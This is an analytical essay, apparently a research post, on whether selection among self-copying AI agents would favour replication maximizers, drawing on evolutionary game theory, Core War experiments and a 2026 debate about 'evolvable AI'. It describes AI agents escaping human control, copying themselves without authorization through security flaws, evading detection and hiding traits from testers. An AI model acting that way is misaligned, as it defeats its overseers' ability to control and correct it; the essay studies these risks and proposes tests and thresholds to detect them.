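Across 96 runs, general strength did rise, with later winners defeating or tying a larger share of 317 human-written warriors that they had not met before. Training against one fixed opponent produced less general warriors. A set of warriors, each trained against a different human-written program, together defeated or tied 96.3% of 294 such programs, but the average warrior defeated or tied only 27.9%.

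Three-way cycles also appeared and were common when each new warrior trained only against the previous winner. Training against as many as ten past winners produced 77% fewer cycles. Average strength against the human-written warriors rose in both versions, so a rising score against a fixed set of opponents does not rule out cycles among the competitors.

The version with more cycles is probably the better guide to an uncontrolled population, where a new type would not have to beat rivals that had already died out.

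### How far these programs are from planning agents

Tierra's operating system gives memory to any program that requests it and processor time to every running program. An AI agent would have to obtain its own compute, but it could plan how to do so, which none of the evolved programs can do. Ray's parasites arose from a random bit change, whereas a planning agent might notice that it could use another agent's resources and start doing so the same day.

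This makes the speed and direction of evolution in these experiments a poor guide to how AI agents would evolve. Exploitation between programs is more likely to carry over, since it took only a single changed bit in a very simple program. More capable agents would have more ways to affect each other, so any single ranking of them by fitness would be less likely to hold.

Any planning in these experiments comes from outside the evolving population. The language model that edited the Core War warriors was not itself copied or selected. In the experiment where copying accuracy rose to 92%, Hintze's evolving models had about 27,000 parameters. The smallest language model that could write a working replicator of this kind on request had 27 billion, about a million times as many.

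## From success at copying to the goal of copying

None of the programs in those experiments had goals, but an AI agent that can plan might. Selection might then leave replication maximizers, agents that want as many copies of themselves as possible, and not just agents that are good at copying themselves. Growth rates alone cannot show whether agents have this goal, because they depend only on what agents do.

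### Different goals, same behavior

Suppose four agents all behave exactly like type B in the compute pool. The first follows a fixed rule for copying itself, and the second wants as many copies of itself as possible. The third wants to prove theorems and expects more copies to prove more of them. The fourth wants to please a customer who likes to see it on many machines. All four have the same invasion fitness in every environment, so selection cannot favor any of them over the others.

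Their goals start to matter when conditions change. Suppose somebody offers each agent a large, permanent supply of compute if it stops copying itself. The theorem-prover might well accept, while the replication maximizer would refuse. Nobody could have predicted this difference from how well the agents copied themselves before the offer.

Animals pursue food, safety and sex, and presumably none of them tries to increase the number of its genes. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Selection leaves an animal with desires and habits that worked for its ancestors, and does not adjust its behavior to its current situation. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses taste as an example. If taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start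 to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Tooby and Cosmides had argued in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that organisms behave adaptively only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to their adaptations.

Humans are the most relevant case because they can plan and know how reproduction works, yet many choose to have fewer children than they could raise. So selection can produce capable planners whose goal is not reproduction. It is less clear that this would last, because reliable contraception has existed for only a few human generations. An agent that copied itself every few days could go through a hundred generations in a year.

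The same question comes up about AI training, where selection comes from developers and reward signals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes several kinds of motives that would lead an AI to behave in ways that keep those motives in use. The AI might want to be selected, or want something close to that, such as reward. It might have almost any long-term aim, since staying in use helps it achieve that aim later. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow motives that together produce the behavior that gets selected. The reasoning carries over to self-copying agents if we replace "staying in use" with "having many copies".

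Mallen and Shlegeris do see a reason to doubt the patchwork. In an unfamiliar situation, an AI may have no narrow motive that fits, while an AI with a more general goal can work out what to do. That general goal could be to make copies for their own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues for the former. An AI that wants success only as a means has to keep checking that success still serves its real aim. If the answer never changes during training, the AI might lose the extra step and end up wanting success for its own sake. In favor of the latter, Mallen and Shlegeris point out that there are, in some sense, vastly more long-term aims than goals of being selected. A reader replied that counting possible goals is not a valid argument without some account of which goals a neural network tends to learn. Both arguments depend on facts about training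 that the theory of selection does not supply.

Selection does act against agents that pursue other aims while they still have rivals. If the theorem-prover spends 4% of its effort on theorems and its copying rate falls from 0.5 to 0.48, it needs 20.8% of the compute to be free, and B, which needs only 20%, replaces it. A theorem-prover that puts off all work on theorems until it has no rivals keeps its copying rate at 0.5, so it has no disadvantage. Selection therefore favors agents that behave like replication maximizers for as long as the competition lasts. That behavior is worrying in itself, but it doesn't require the agents to have replication as their goal.

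### An agent that picks the best strategy

The best argument that replication maximizers would win is about flexibility. Let P be a planner that works out, in any environment E, which of the available fixed types would grow fastest there, and then behaves like that type. Its fitness is

ρ(P,E) = the maximum of ρ(X,E) over all fixed types X.

Now let P be the resident. Its own fitness is zero, as it is for every resident, so for every fixed type X

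ρ(X,E(P)) ≤ ρ(P,E(P)) = 0.

No fixed type can invade. The planner can also invade any resident that is not an ESS, because some fixed type can grow there and the planner can imitate it.

This argument does not require an optimization principle, so it applies even to the fast copiers, raiders and defended agents that replace each other in a cycle. The planner can invade all three because it behaves like a raider among fast copiers, like a defended agent among raiders and like a fast copier among defended agents.

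In a fluctuating environment, a planner can grow faster than any fixed type. In the boom-and-bust example, a planner that acted like type F in good periods and like type H in bad ones would multiply by 2.56 × 0.79, or about 2.02, over one good and one bad period. Over the same two periods, H multiplies by 1.32 and F stays the same size.

The proof has limits even if its assumptions hold. If the resident is already an ESS, the planner's invasion fitness is zero, so it could spread only by luck. In the boom-and-bust example, an agent with the rule "act like F when times are good and like H when they are bad" would do as well as the planner without having copying as a goal. The proof also uses only P's behavior, so a theorem-prover that chose the same strategies to prove more theorems later would be just as hard to invade.

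### The cost of planning

Planning also uses compute that an agent could spend on copying. Suppose this lowers a planner's growth rate by k = 0.02 per week. The table shows what happens to a few planners in the original compute pool.

| Resident | Free share of compute | Fastest-growing fixed type | Its growth per week | Planner's growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | C | +0.12 | +0.10 |
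| D | 30% | B | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| C | 25% | B | +0.025 | +0.005 |
| B | 20% | B | 0 | −0.02 |

The planner can invade A, D and C but not B. The planner's fitness is at most −k whenever the resident is an ESS.

Planners also cannot keep the pool if they occupy it first. They would imitate B and settle with 24% of the compute free, because they need slightly more free compute to support the planning. B would then grow at 0.5 × 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.02 per week and replace them. A planner that foresaw this might work out B's strategy once and pass it on to its copies as a fixed instruction. Those copies would spread faster than the planner's other copies, and they would no longer need the goal that led to the instruction.

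So planning helps only if conditions keep changing. If a fixed rule lowers an agent's fitness by 0.1 per week whenever it is the wrong rule, and planning lowers it by 0.02 per week all the time, the planner has the higher fitness once the rule is wrong more than a fifth of the time. The result also depends on the ecology, as the circle of three types shows. While the types take turns as residents, this planner can invade each of them, growing at 0.14, 0.05 and 0.03 per week. But if all three are present and settle at steady shares, each has a fitness of zero, and the planner shrinks at 0.02 per week.

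A variety of tasks can have the same effect as changing conditions. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton compare players that always take the same action with players that work out the best response to each opponent. In a single game, if working out responses carries any penalty, however small, a fixed action is the only stable strategy. When players face two different games and are penalized for each separate rule they use, selection can again favor players with one general goal, because that goal covers both games.

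In the simulations, the penalty for each extra rule had to be at least about a hundred times the penalty for the general ability to work out responses before players with a general goal reliably took over. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that this may look unrealistic, but argue that learning a rule for every new situation could be that demanding. For AI agents that do many kinds of work, it seems plausible to me that the benefits of general planning would outweigh its penalty. But the general goals that won in these simulations often included increasing or reducing opponents' gains, depending on the games, rather than simple self-interest.

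### When rivals can detect an agent's goals

The proof also assumes that rivals treat the planner exactly as they would treat the type it imitates. That assumption can fail if rivals can detect the planner's goal.

Suppose two agents sell the same service, and each decides how much compute to put into it. If they use x and y units, each unit earns 12 − x − y, because more supply lowers the price. The agent that uses x units gains x(12 − x − y), which it spends on copies. It gains the most when x is (12 − y)/2. Two flexible agents that want only their own gain therefore each use 4 units and gain 16.

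If one of them overestimates by 3 what each unit earns, and the rival knows this, the overconfident agent uses 6 units and the rival does best to cut back to 3. The overconfident agent then gains 18 and the rival 9. Flexible, self-interested agents gain 16 when paired with each other, so the overconfident type spreads in a population of them.

A planner could also use 6 units, but a rival that expects the planner to adjust has no reason to give way. The rival keeps using 4, and the planner's best response is to go back to 4 as well. The overconfident agent does better because it cannot be persuaded to stop using 6. A planner might rewrite itself to have the same bias, in a way that rivals could check, but it would then have given up the goal of maximizing its own gain.

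Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002; journal version 2007) use a game of this form in *What to Maximize If You Must* as an example of a much more general result. In almost every game where actions vary smoothly, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias benefits a player if opponents can see it. A small step away from the best choice hardly changes the player's gain directly, but the bias behind it can change the opponent's action by much more. An agent that overestimates earnings by 0.3 uses 4.2 units. If the rival stayed at 4, the agent's gain would fall from 16 to 15.96. Because the rival drops to 3.9, the gain rises to 16.38.

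Heifetz and colleagues conclude that selection would not lead to a population of agents that simply maximize their actual gains. If we read "gain" as growth, this counts directly against replication maximizers wherever goals are visible. (The result does not cover every game. With only a few possible actions, a small bias may not change anybody's choice.)

Biased agents can also make each other worse off. If agents in the compute game can have any degree of overconfidence, the population settles where everyone overestimates earnings by 2.4. If they can instead vary in how much they care about a rival's gain, the population settles on mild spite, where each agent values a rival's gain at minus one third of an equal gain of its own. So the goal that evolves depends partly on which goals can arise.

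| Agents | Compute used by each | Gain of each |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible and self-interested | 4 | 16 |
| Overconfident by 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.52 |
| Mildly spiteful | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Cooperating | 3 | 18 |

A commitment to retaliate can do better than any of the biases. Suppose one agent chooses first and the other sees the choice and responds. If the responder is flexible and self-interested, the first mover uses 6 units, the responder settles for 3, and the responder gains 9. Suppose instead the responder is committed to using 3 units if the first mover does, and otherwise to flooding the market until neither earns anything. A self-interested first mover that knows this uses 3, and both gain 18. A flexible agent could not make this threat credibly, because carrying it out would hurt the responder.

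Agents can also commit to cooperate with their own kind. In the overconfident population, suppose a few newcomers use 4.8 units against everyone else but 3 units when they recognize each other. They do as well as the residents in most meetings and gain 18 instead of 11.52 when they meet each other, so they spread. Biologists and economists call this a "secret handshake". *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) used this kind of reasoning to show that when agents can have any goal and everyone can see it, a stable outcome must be efficient. The result is for games with a limited list of actions. If the list here included 3 units, the result would rule out all the less profitable outcomes in the table.

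The handshake has to reveal an agent's real goal, because a newcomer that merely imitated the signal could use 4.5 units against a partner's 3 and gain 20.25. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that recognizing partners takes extra computation. While the newcomers are rare, they nearly always meet residents and gain nothing extra from those encounters, so even a small computational burden can stop them from spreading.

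Fixed behavior can also protect an agent from bullying. Suppose an agent always uses 4 units, whoever it meets. An opponent that overestimates earnings by 3 then uses 5.5 units and gains only 13.75. Residents gain 16 when they meet each other, so the opponent cannot invade. The flexible agent was easy to exploit because it always chose what earned it the most given its opponent's behavior.

How far this applies to AI agents depends on whether they can see each other's goals. If they cannot, Dekel and colleagues show that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual gains, which here means 4 units each. The formula derived by Heifetz and colleagues implies that the stable overestimate falls from 2.4 to about 1.3 if agents can see each other's goals in only half of their meetings, and to about 0.26 if they can do so in only a tenth.

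The quality of the information may matter more than how often agents get it. According to Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, Dekel and colleagues found that a signal which fully reveals an opponent's goal can upset an otherwise stable outcome even if it is very rare. Pardo shows that a signal which reveals almost nothing leaves every strict Nash equilibrium stable, however common it is. (A Nash equilibrium is strict if anyone who switched would do worse.)

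Software agents might be able to show each other their weights and instructions, which no animal can do. They might also show one set of instructions and run another. Heifetz and colleagues consider agents that can exaggerate at some loss to themselves, and find that the population settles on agents that are overconfident but appear even more overconfident than they are.

### Goals for agents that live among their copies

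Agents often compete with their own copies, in which case simple self-interest may not describe the winners, even if agents can't see each other's goals. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, study a population divided into many small groups, with some offspring moving between them. They ask whether there is a goal such that individuals who freely pursued it would settle on exactly the strategies that no mutant can invade. Like Grafen, they ask what individuals *appear* to maximize, but they follow a mutant's descendants over many generations.

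They test two goals without assuming that selection is weak. One is an individual's own fitness plus its neighbors' fitness weighted by relatedness, which is how textbooks usually describe inclusive fitness. The other is the individual's own fitness averaged over imagined cases in which some neighbors do what it does, with each case weighted by how likely those neighbors are to belong to its lineage.

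Neither goal works in general. The number of relatives in a group depends on how well the lineage has done there so far, so a new strategy can change the weights. When there is only one candidate strategy, the imagined-neighbors goal predicts the result if a slight change in strategy doesn't alter relatedness. The textbook goal also works if, in addition, the effect of each individual's action on fitness doesn't depend on what the others do. If all offspring leave home and mix completely, both goals reduce to the individual's own fitness, and both are correct.

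Lehmann and colleagues get a much more general result when selection is weak, meaning that the strategies make only a small difference to survival or reproduction. The right goal for groups of two is then to maximize

(1 − λ)(1 − r) π(x,y) + (1 − λ) r π(x,x) + λ(1 − r) [π(x,y) − π(y,x)].

Here π(x,y) is what an individual gains by playing x against y, r is relatedness, and λ measures how strongly neighbors compete for the same places. The three terms represent self-interest, what each would gain if both acted alike, and rivalry. This works for any game in which strategies affect only reproduction or only survival, and not migration.

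We can apply it to the compute game. Suppose two agents share each site, one place opens up at a time, and half of all new copies move to other sites. Then r is 1/3 and λ is 1/7, so the weights on the three terms are about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.10. The stable choice is 3.75 units, slightly below the 4 units that self-interest alone would give. If almost no copies moved, neighbors would nearly always be relatives. The stable choice would still be 3.6 units, well above the 3 units that would be best for both, because relatives that stay at home also compete with each other for places.

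An observer might reasonably say that these agents care about themselves, value acting as they would want others to act, and resent being outdone. Lehmann and colleagues call this "as if" behavior and note that goal functions other than this formula can produce the same choices. They separate this from the question of which goals would evolve in creatures that really have goals. They guess that the same formula would resist invasion under weak selection if individuals could not recognize each other's types.

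In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha says he thinks it can be useful to treat an evolved organism as an agent with a goal if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all contribute to the same overall end. Some genes break that unity, for instance by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm while reducing the animal's fertility. An AI agent could have the same problem if a piece of its code spread by getting other agents to install it, whether or not this helped the agent that carried it. It would then be unclear whether the agent was supposed to be maximizing copies of itself or of that code.

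Okasha also distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one, as people do when they say that nature "chooses" the best design. It can be useful to describe a plant as if it wanted light, even though it doesn't want anything. Describing AI agents this way carries an additional risk of confusion, because they might have real goals that differ from the ones their evolutionary history suggests.

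### Its own copies or copies in total

An agent that does want copies might want its own lineage to grow as fast as possible, or it might want there to be as many agents like it as possible. In the compute pool, B happens to serve both goals, because it displaces A and supports a larger population. In the model of Lehmann and colleagues, however, the population size is constant. The working-paper version notes that average fitness is therefore always one, whichever type is resident.

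In the effort contest, the goal of expanding one's own lineage conflicts with the goal of having many agents, because a type that fights harder takes over but leaves fewer agents in total. An agent that cared about the total would not make the extra effort, and one that did would replace it. Selection therefore favors the first goal over the second, if it favors either.

An agent's choices also depend on which copies it counts as its own. Suppose 100 agents, all copies of one another, each have effort 9. If each cares only about its direct descendants, none will cut its effort to 1, because an agent that did so alone would lose about 0.9 units a week. If each counts every copy of the type as equally its own, all 100 would want to cut their effort together, since the compute could then support 500 of them. But they would need a way to recognize and keep out newcomers, because a newcomer that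 fought harder could still take over.

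## Whether AI populations would meet the theory's conditions

The examples so far have assumed that agents control their own copying. At present, people mostly decide which AI systems run and how many copies of each exist, so we first need to ask whether selection among self-copying agents would happen at all. Researchers argued about this in 2026, largely in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

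### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute began in April with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes two scenarios. In the *breeder* scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish copying in such environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

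Boudry and Friederich had already drawn much the same distinction in *The Selfish Machine*, in response to Hendrycks. They compare current AI to domesticated animals, meaning animals whose reproduction people control. Breeders have made many dog breeds meek and obedient, and a dog that bites people is unlikely to be bred. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection all hold among these dogs, but selection works against aggression. They do not claim that domesticated AI is necessarily safe, since an army that selected the deadliest AI weapons would also be domesticating them.

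Müller and colleagues think the comparison with animal breeding is falsely reassuring. One reason, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect whether people could control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control. Müller and colleagues also object that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and criminals will prefer different variants.

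Boudry responded in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and answers these objections in a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of breeders with no central plan, and Boudry thinks such varied preferences make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. Boudry also disputes the paper's example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the best versions become parents. Boudry considers this breeding because people chose the coding tests used to pick the best versions.

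PNAS published a condensed version of these arguments as a commentary in July, with a reply from the original authors. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, and that behavioral tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. If people used the system a million times a day, that failure would happen about ten times a day.

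Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for millennia without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a dog with a hidden fault can bite only the people near it, while a popular AI model runs in many places at once. The chess example is not very reassuring either, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent may have money, passwords and access to other machines.

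Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. Boudry finds it plausible that somebody will eventually release self-copying AI, by accident or on purpose, and supports a ban on doing so. The disagreement is about how close this is. AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization by exploiting security flaws, according to Müller and colleagues, and in October 2026 Anthropic was warning that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*

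The choice between breeder and ecosystem also matters for maximization. If breeders always use the same benchmark, selection may maximize performance on that benchmark. In an ecosystem, agents succeed by copying themselves, but no one holds the standard for success fixed, and it can change with every new type of agent. So selection can maximize replication only in one of the unusual ecosystems that have an optimization principle.

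### Exact copies and redesigned ones

If agents do escape human control, the method for calculating invasion fitness relies on several assumptions about them. Meeting these assumptions would not show that selection maximizes anything, because the fast copiers, raiders and defended agents met them all and still replaced each other in a cycle. But if an assumption fails, selection can become more or less likely to settle on the type with the highest score.

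Near-exact copying should be easy for software. For complex cells, *The Selfish Machine* cites a mutation rate of at most about one error per ten billion letters of DNA each generation. A copied file can be identical to the original, and an agent can check that it is. But agents also have notes, instructions and tools, which they may change while they run and then pass on.

Suppose type B in the compute pool rewrites its instructions whenever it copies itself, and 30% of the copies fail immediately. Its effective copying rate drops from 0.5 to 0.35 per week, so it needs 0.1/0.35, or about 29%, of the compute to be free. Type C needs only 25%, so it replaces B. Copying errors change which type wins here, but they don't weaken the case for maximization, because the pool still has a single score, which now also depends on how reliably a type copies itself.

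The theory also assumes that new types are rare, and many of its results assume that they differ only slightly from their parents. An agent that can plan might instead redesign itself completely. The model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows how much faster this could be. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and individuals that choose the other leave no copies. For AI agents, the choice could be between two cloud providers, only one of which will have spare machines. If the first provider has them 80% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its agents go there. If all of them went there, the lineage would die out the first time that provider was full.

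Now suppose the odds used to be even, so nearly every lineage still splits its agents equally and only one agent in a million belongs to a lineage that uses the 80% rule. Selection alone takes roughly 85 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth. If each generation learns enough to close a fifth of the gap between its split and the 80% rule, and passes on what it has learned, recovery takes only 12 generations, even if no agent started with the right rule. Agents that also try several variants of themselves and keep the best one adapt even faster.

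Selection then has less influence over which traits evolve, and the standard agents use to judge their variants has more. In the same model, if that standard is wrong, trying more variants only brings agents to the wrong behavior sooner. Selection can correct the error, but slowly. Agents that redesigned themselves to prove better theorems might therefore become worse at copying themselves for many generations. This weakens the case for replication maximizers, at least in the short run.

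*The Selfish Machine* suggests that AIs able to plan their own evolution would not be subject to blind selection. That seems right for a single AI that controls all its successors. But if many agents each plan for their own descendants, the lineages still compete, and those whose plans produce more copies become more common.

If a population has an optimization principle, redesign makes it more likely to reach the highest score, because a large change can move it past lower peaks where small changes would leave it stuck.

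Where a population has no such score, large changes can make that obvious sooner. In the earlier model of agents that specialize in different kinds of work, a population that starts at x = 2 and changes in small steps cannot split until it nears the work in greatest demand. But a redesigned type at x = −1 would hardly compete with a resident at 2, so each could invade the other, and both would persist long before the population reached that point.

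### Traits that pass between agents

In the theory, an agent gets its traits only from its parent, but AI agents could also get them from each other. Müller and colleagues argue, according to Stuff, that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them and add it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes from other bacteria.

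A trait that spreads this way can succeed even if it makes agents worse at copying themselves. Suppose B agents have settled in the pool and one of them picks up a piece of code that gets other agents to install it. The code attracts attention, which raises a carrier's rate of loss from 0.10 to 0.12 per week. A carrier also passes the code to other agents at 0.1 per week times the share of the pool they occupy, which is 80%. While carriers are rare, their numbers grow at

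0.10 − 0.12 + 0.08 = +0.06 per week.

The first number is their copying rate, and the last is the rate at which they convert other agents. Once every agent has the code, the population settles at 76,000 instead of 80,000. Agents without the code can't come back, because their lower loss rate would gain them only 0.02 per week, while carriers would convert them at 0.076 per week.

This weakens the case that selection produces agents that are good at copying themselves. The successful replicator in the example is the piece of code, and the agents that carry it do worse than before.

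Shared updates could temporarily stop selection. If one developer sends the same update to every running agent, all differences between agents in the updated traits disappear at once, and selection can't act on those traits until new differences arise.

### A few large operators

Eighty thousand agents make a large population if each succeeds or fails separately. But suppose five companies or criminal groups run all of them, and each always switches all its agents to a new type together. For the purposes of selection, the population then has only five members, and luck matters much more.

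In a standard model, at each step a randomly chosen operator adopts a type already in use. Its chance of adopting each type is proportional to both how well that type does and how many operators use it. The table shows how often a new type that starts with one operator eventually takes over.

| Number of operators | New type is 10% better | New type is equally good | New type is 10% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
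| 5 | 24% | 20% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% | Practically never |

A worse type has almost no chance of taking over when there are a thousand operators, but with five it succeeds two thirds as often as a better type. So even if a score exists, the type with the highest score will often lose in a small population.

Large operators also have a reason not to compete hard for compute. An operator that runs half the agents in a pool would take much of any extra compute from its own copies. The same effect restrained related agents in the effort contest.

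### No time to settle

Invasion-fitness theory normally assumes that one takeover finishes before the next new type appears. Ten B agents that enter a compute pool full of A agents grow at a rate of at most 0.1 per week, so they need at least 80 weeks to catch up with A. If a new variant appeared every week, dozens would appear before B caught up.

This may not matter if a single score ranks the types in the pool. Among any fixed set of types, the one that can survive on the least free compute still wins eventually, although better types may keep arriving before it does. Timing matters more when types beat each other in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), because it can determine whether each dominates in turn or they coexist.

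Rapid expansion strengthens the case for one kind of maximization, since it favors the fastest copiers, but only while compute is plentiful.

### How many things limit the agents

Whether a population has an optimization principle depends more on how its environment limits growth than on these assumptions. Self-copying agents would need compute and money, have to avoid detection, and face rival agents and people who change their defenses. If these limits are independent, selection is unlikely to maximize a single score, because an optimization principle requires the environment to affect the sign of every type's fitness through one number.

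Several limits can still act as a single limit. If every agent earns money in the same way and buys compute at the same price, the price of compute relative to earnings may be the only thing about the environment that affects whether a newcomer can spread. This stops being true if some agents steal their compute, or if they sell to different customers, as the translators and coders did.

Detection can also combine with a shortage of compute. Suppose owners search harder as the pool fills up, which adds 0.25 per week times the occupied share of the pool to every agent's rate of loss. Copying slows at the same time because less compute is free. Both effects depend only on the occupied share, so each type has a maximum occupied share that it can tolerate:

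(c − m) / (c + 0.25).

The population has two limits but one score, which is 0.57 for C, 0.53 for B, 0.48 for A and 0.38 for D. C wins, whereas B won when compute was the only limit.

The score no longer exists if owners search for agents that resemble ones they have already found. Suppose each type has an additional rate of loss equal to 0.25 per week times its own share of the pool. When B has settled, owners are not searching for C, and a few C agents grow at 0.17 per week. When C has settled, a few B agents grow at 0.11 per week. Each type can invade the other, so no single score can rank them.

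Targeted searches are probably the more realistic case, since antivirus software has long looked for code it recognizes. Boudry expects the fight against escaped AI to resemble the one against computer viruses, in which a new virus has an advantage until defenders learn to recognize it. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect controls to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. They are much more worried than Boudry that the defenders would lose, but both comparisons imply that human responses would keep changing which types do well, so a single score probably could not rank the agents throughout.

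### Testing every pair

Researchers could check for a single score by experimenting with variants of an agent in a closed environment. They would let one variant multiply until its population stabilized, add a few copies of another, and measure whether the second variant increased. They would then swap the two and repeat this for every pair. With n variants, this takes n(n − 1) trials, or 12 for four variants and 90 for ten.

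If two variants can each invade the other, or neither can, no single score fits the results. If every pair has one winner, the researchers can count how many others each variant beats. The variants form a ranking if all the counts are different, and at least three variants form a cycle if any two counts are the same. In the original compute pool, B beats three types, C beats two, D beats one and A beats none. Among the fast copiers, raiders and defended agents, each beats one other.

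The researchers need to introduce enough founders that a type able to invade is unlikely to die out by chance, but few enough that it is still rare. If a type has an R0 of 1.02, the lines of all ten founders would die out about 82% of the time, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the type could not invade. With 300 founders, at least one line would nearly always survive, and the type would still be rare among 60,000 residents.

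The test environment also has to include the limits that agents would face outside it, because the wrong kind of scarcity could reverse the ranking, as it did for A and B. Some trials should include three or more variants at once, because pairwise contests can fail to predict the survivor, as they did for the bacteria in shaken flasks. Agents that knew they were in a test might behave differently. *The Selfish Machine* acknowledges that an AI could work out what people were selecting for and hide traits that would count against it.

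A mutual invasion, a mutual exclusion or a cycle would show that selection does not maximize any single quantity in that environment. A consistent ranking of the variants would be weaker evidence that it does, because the next variant might not fit the ranking. The researchers could test the ranking by using it to predict how a new variant would do before they added it.

A more basic check is whether an AI system could start to evolve at all. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties:

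- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without a person's involvement;
- whether changes to its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- how new variants arise, for example through rewriting or further training;
- what selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, market success or avoiding detection;
- what the system can reach, including web browsers, cloud computers and robots.

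Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of how each version descends from earlier ones, and to release only systems that stay below set limits. One proposed limit is that no system may acquire cloud computing by itself. Researchers could use these checks to tell whether selection could operate, and the pairwise test to tell whether it had a single direction. The records would help with both by showing which variants had replaced which.

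### Harm without maximization

A population can be dangerous even if selection maximizes nothing. The summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects without being smarter than they are. It also argues that AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

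Boudry accepts that a virus can do a lot of damage without wanting anything, but notes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become milder. These precedents are encouraging, though *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* concedes that early humans, as an exception, drove several large animals extinct. A parasite that depends on its host also has less to gain from destroying it than an AI agent that could run its machines without people would have from destroying them.

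Maximization does not imply danger either. On a sealed test server, selection could make agents steadily better at surviving on scarce compute without harming anyone.

Whether selection maximizes anything matters little to the people who own the machines. In the cycle of fast copiers, raiders and defended agents, for example, selection maximizes nothing, but the owners get back at most a third of their compute whichever type has taken over.
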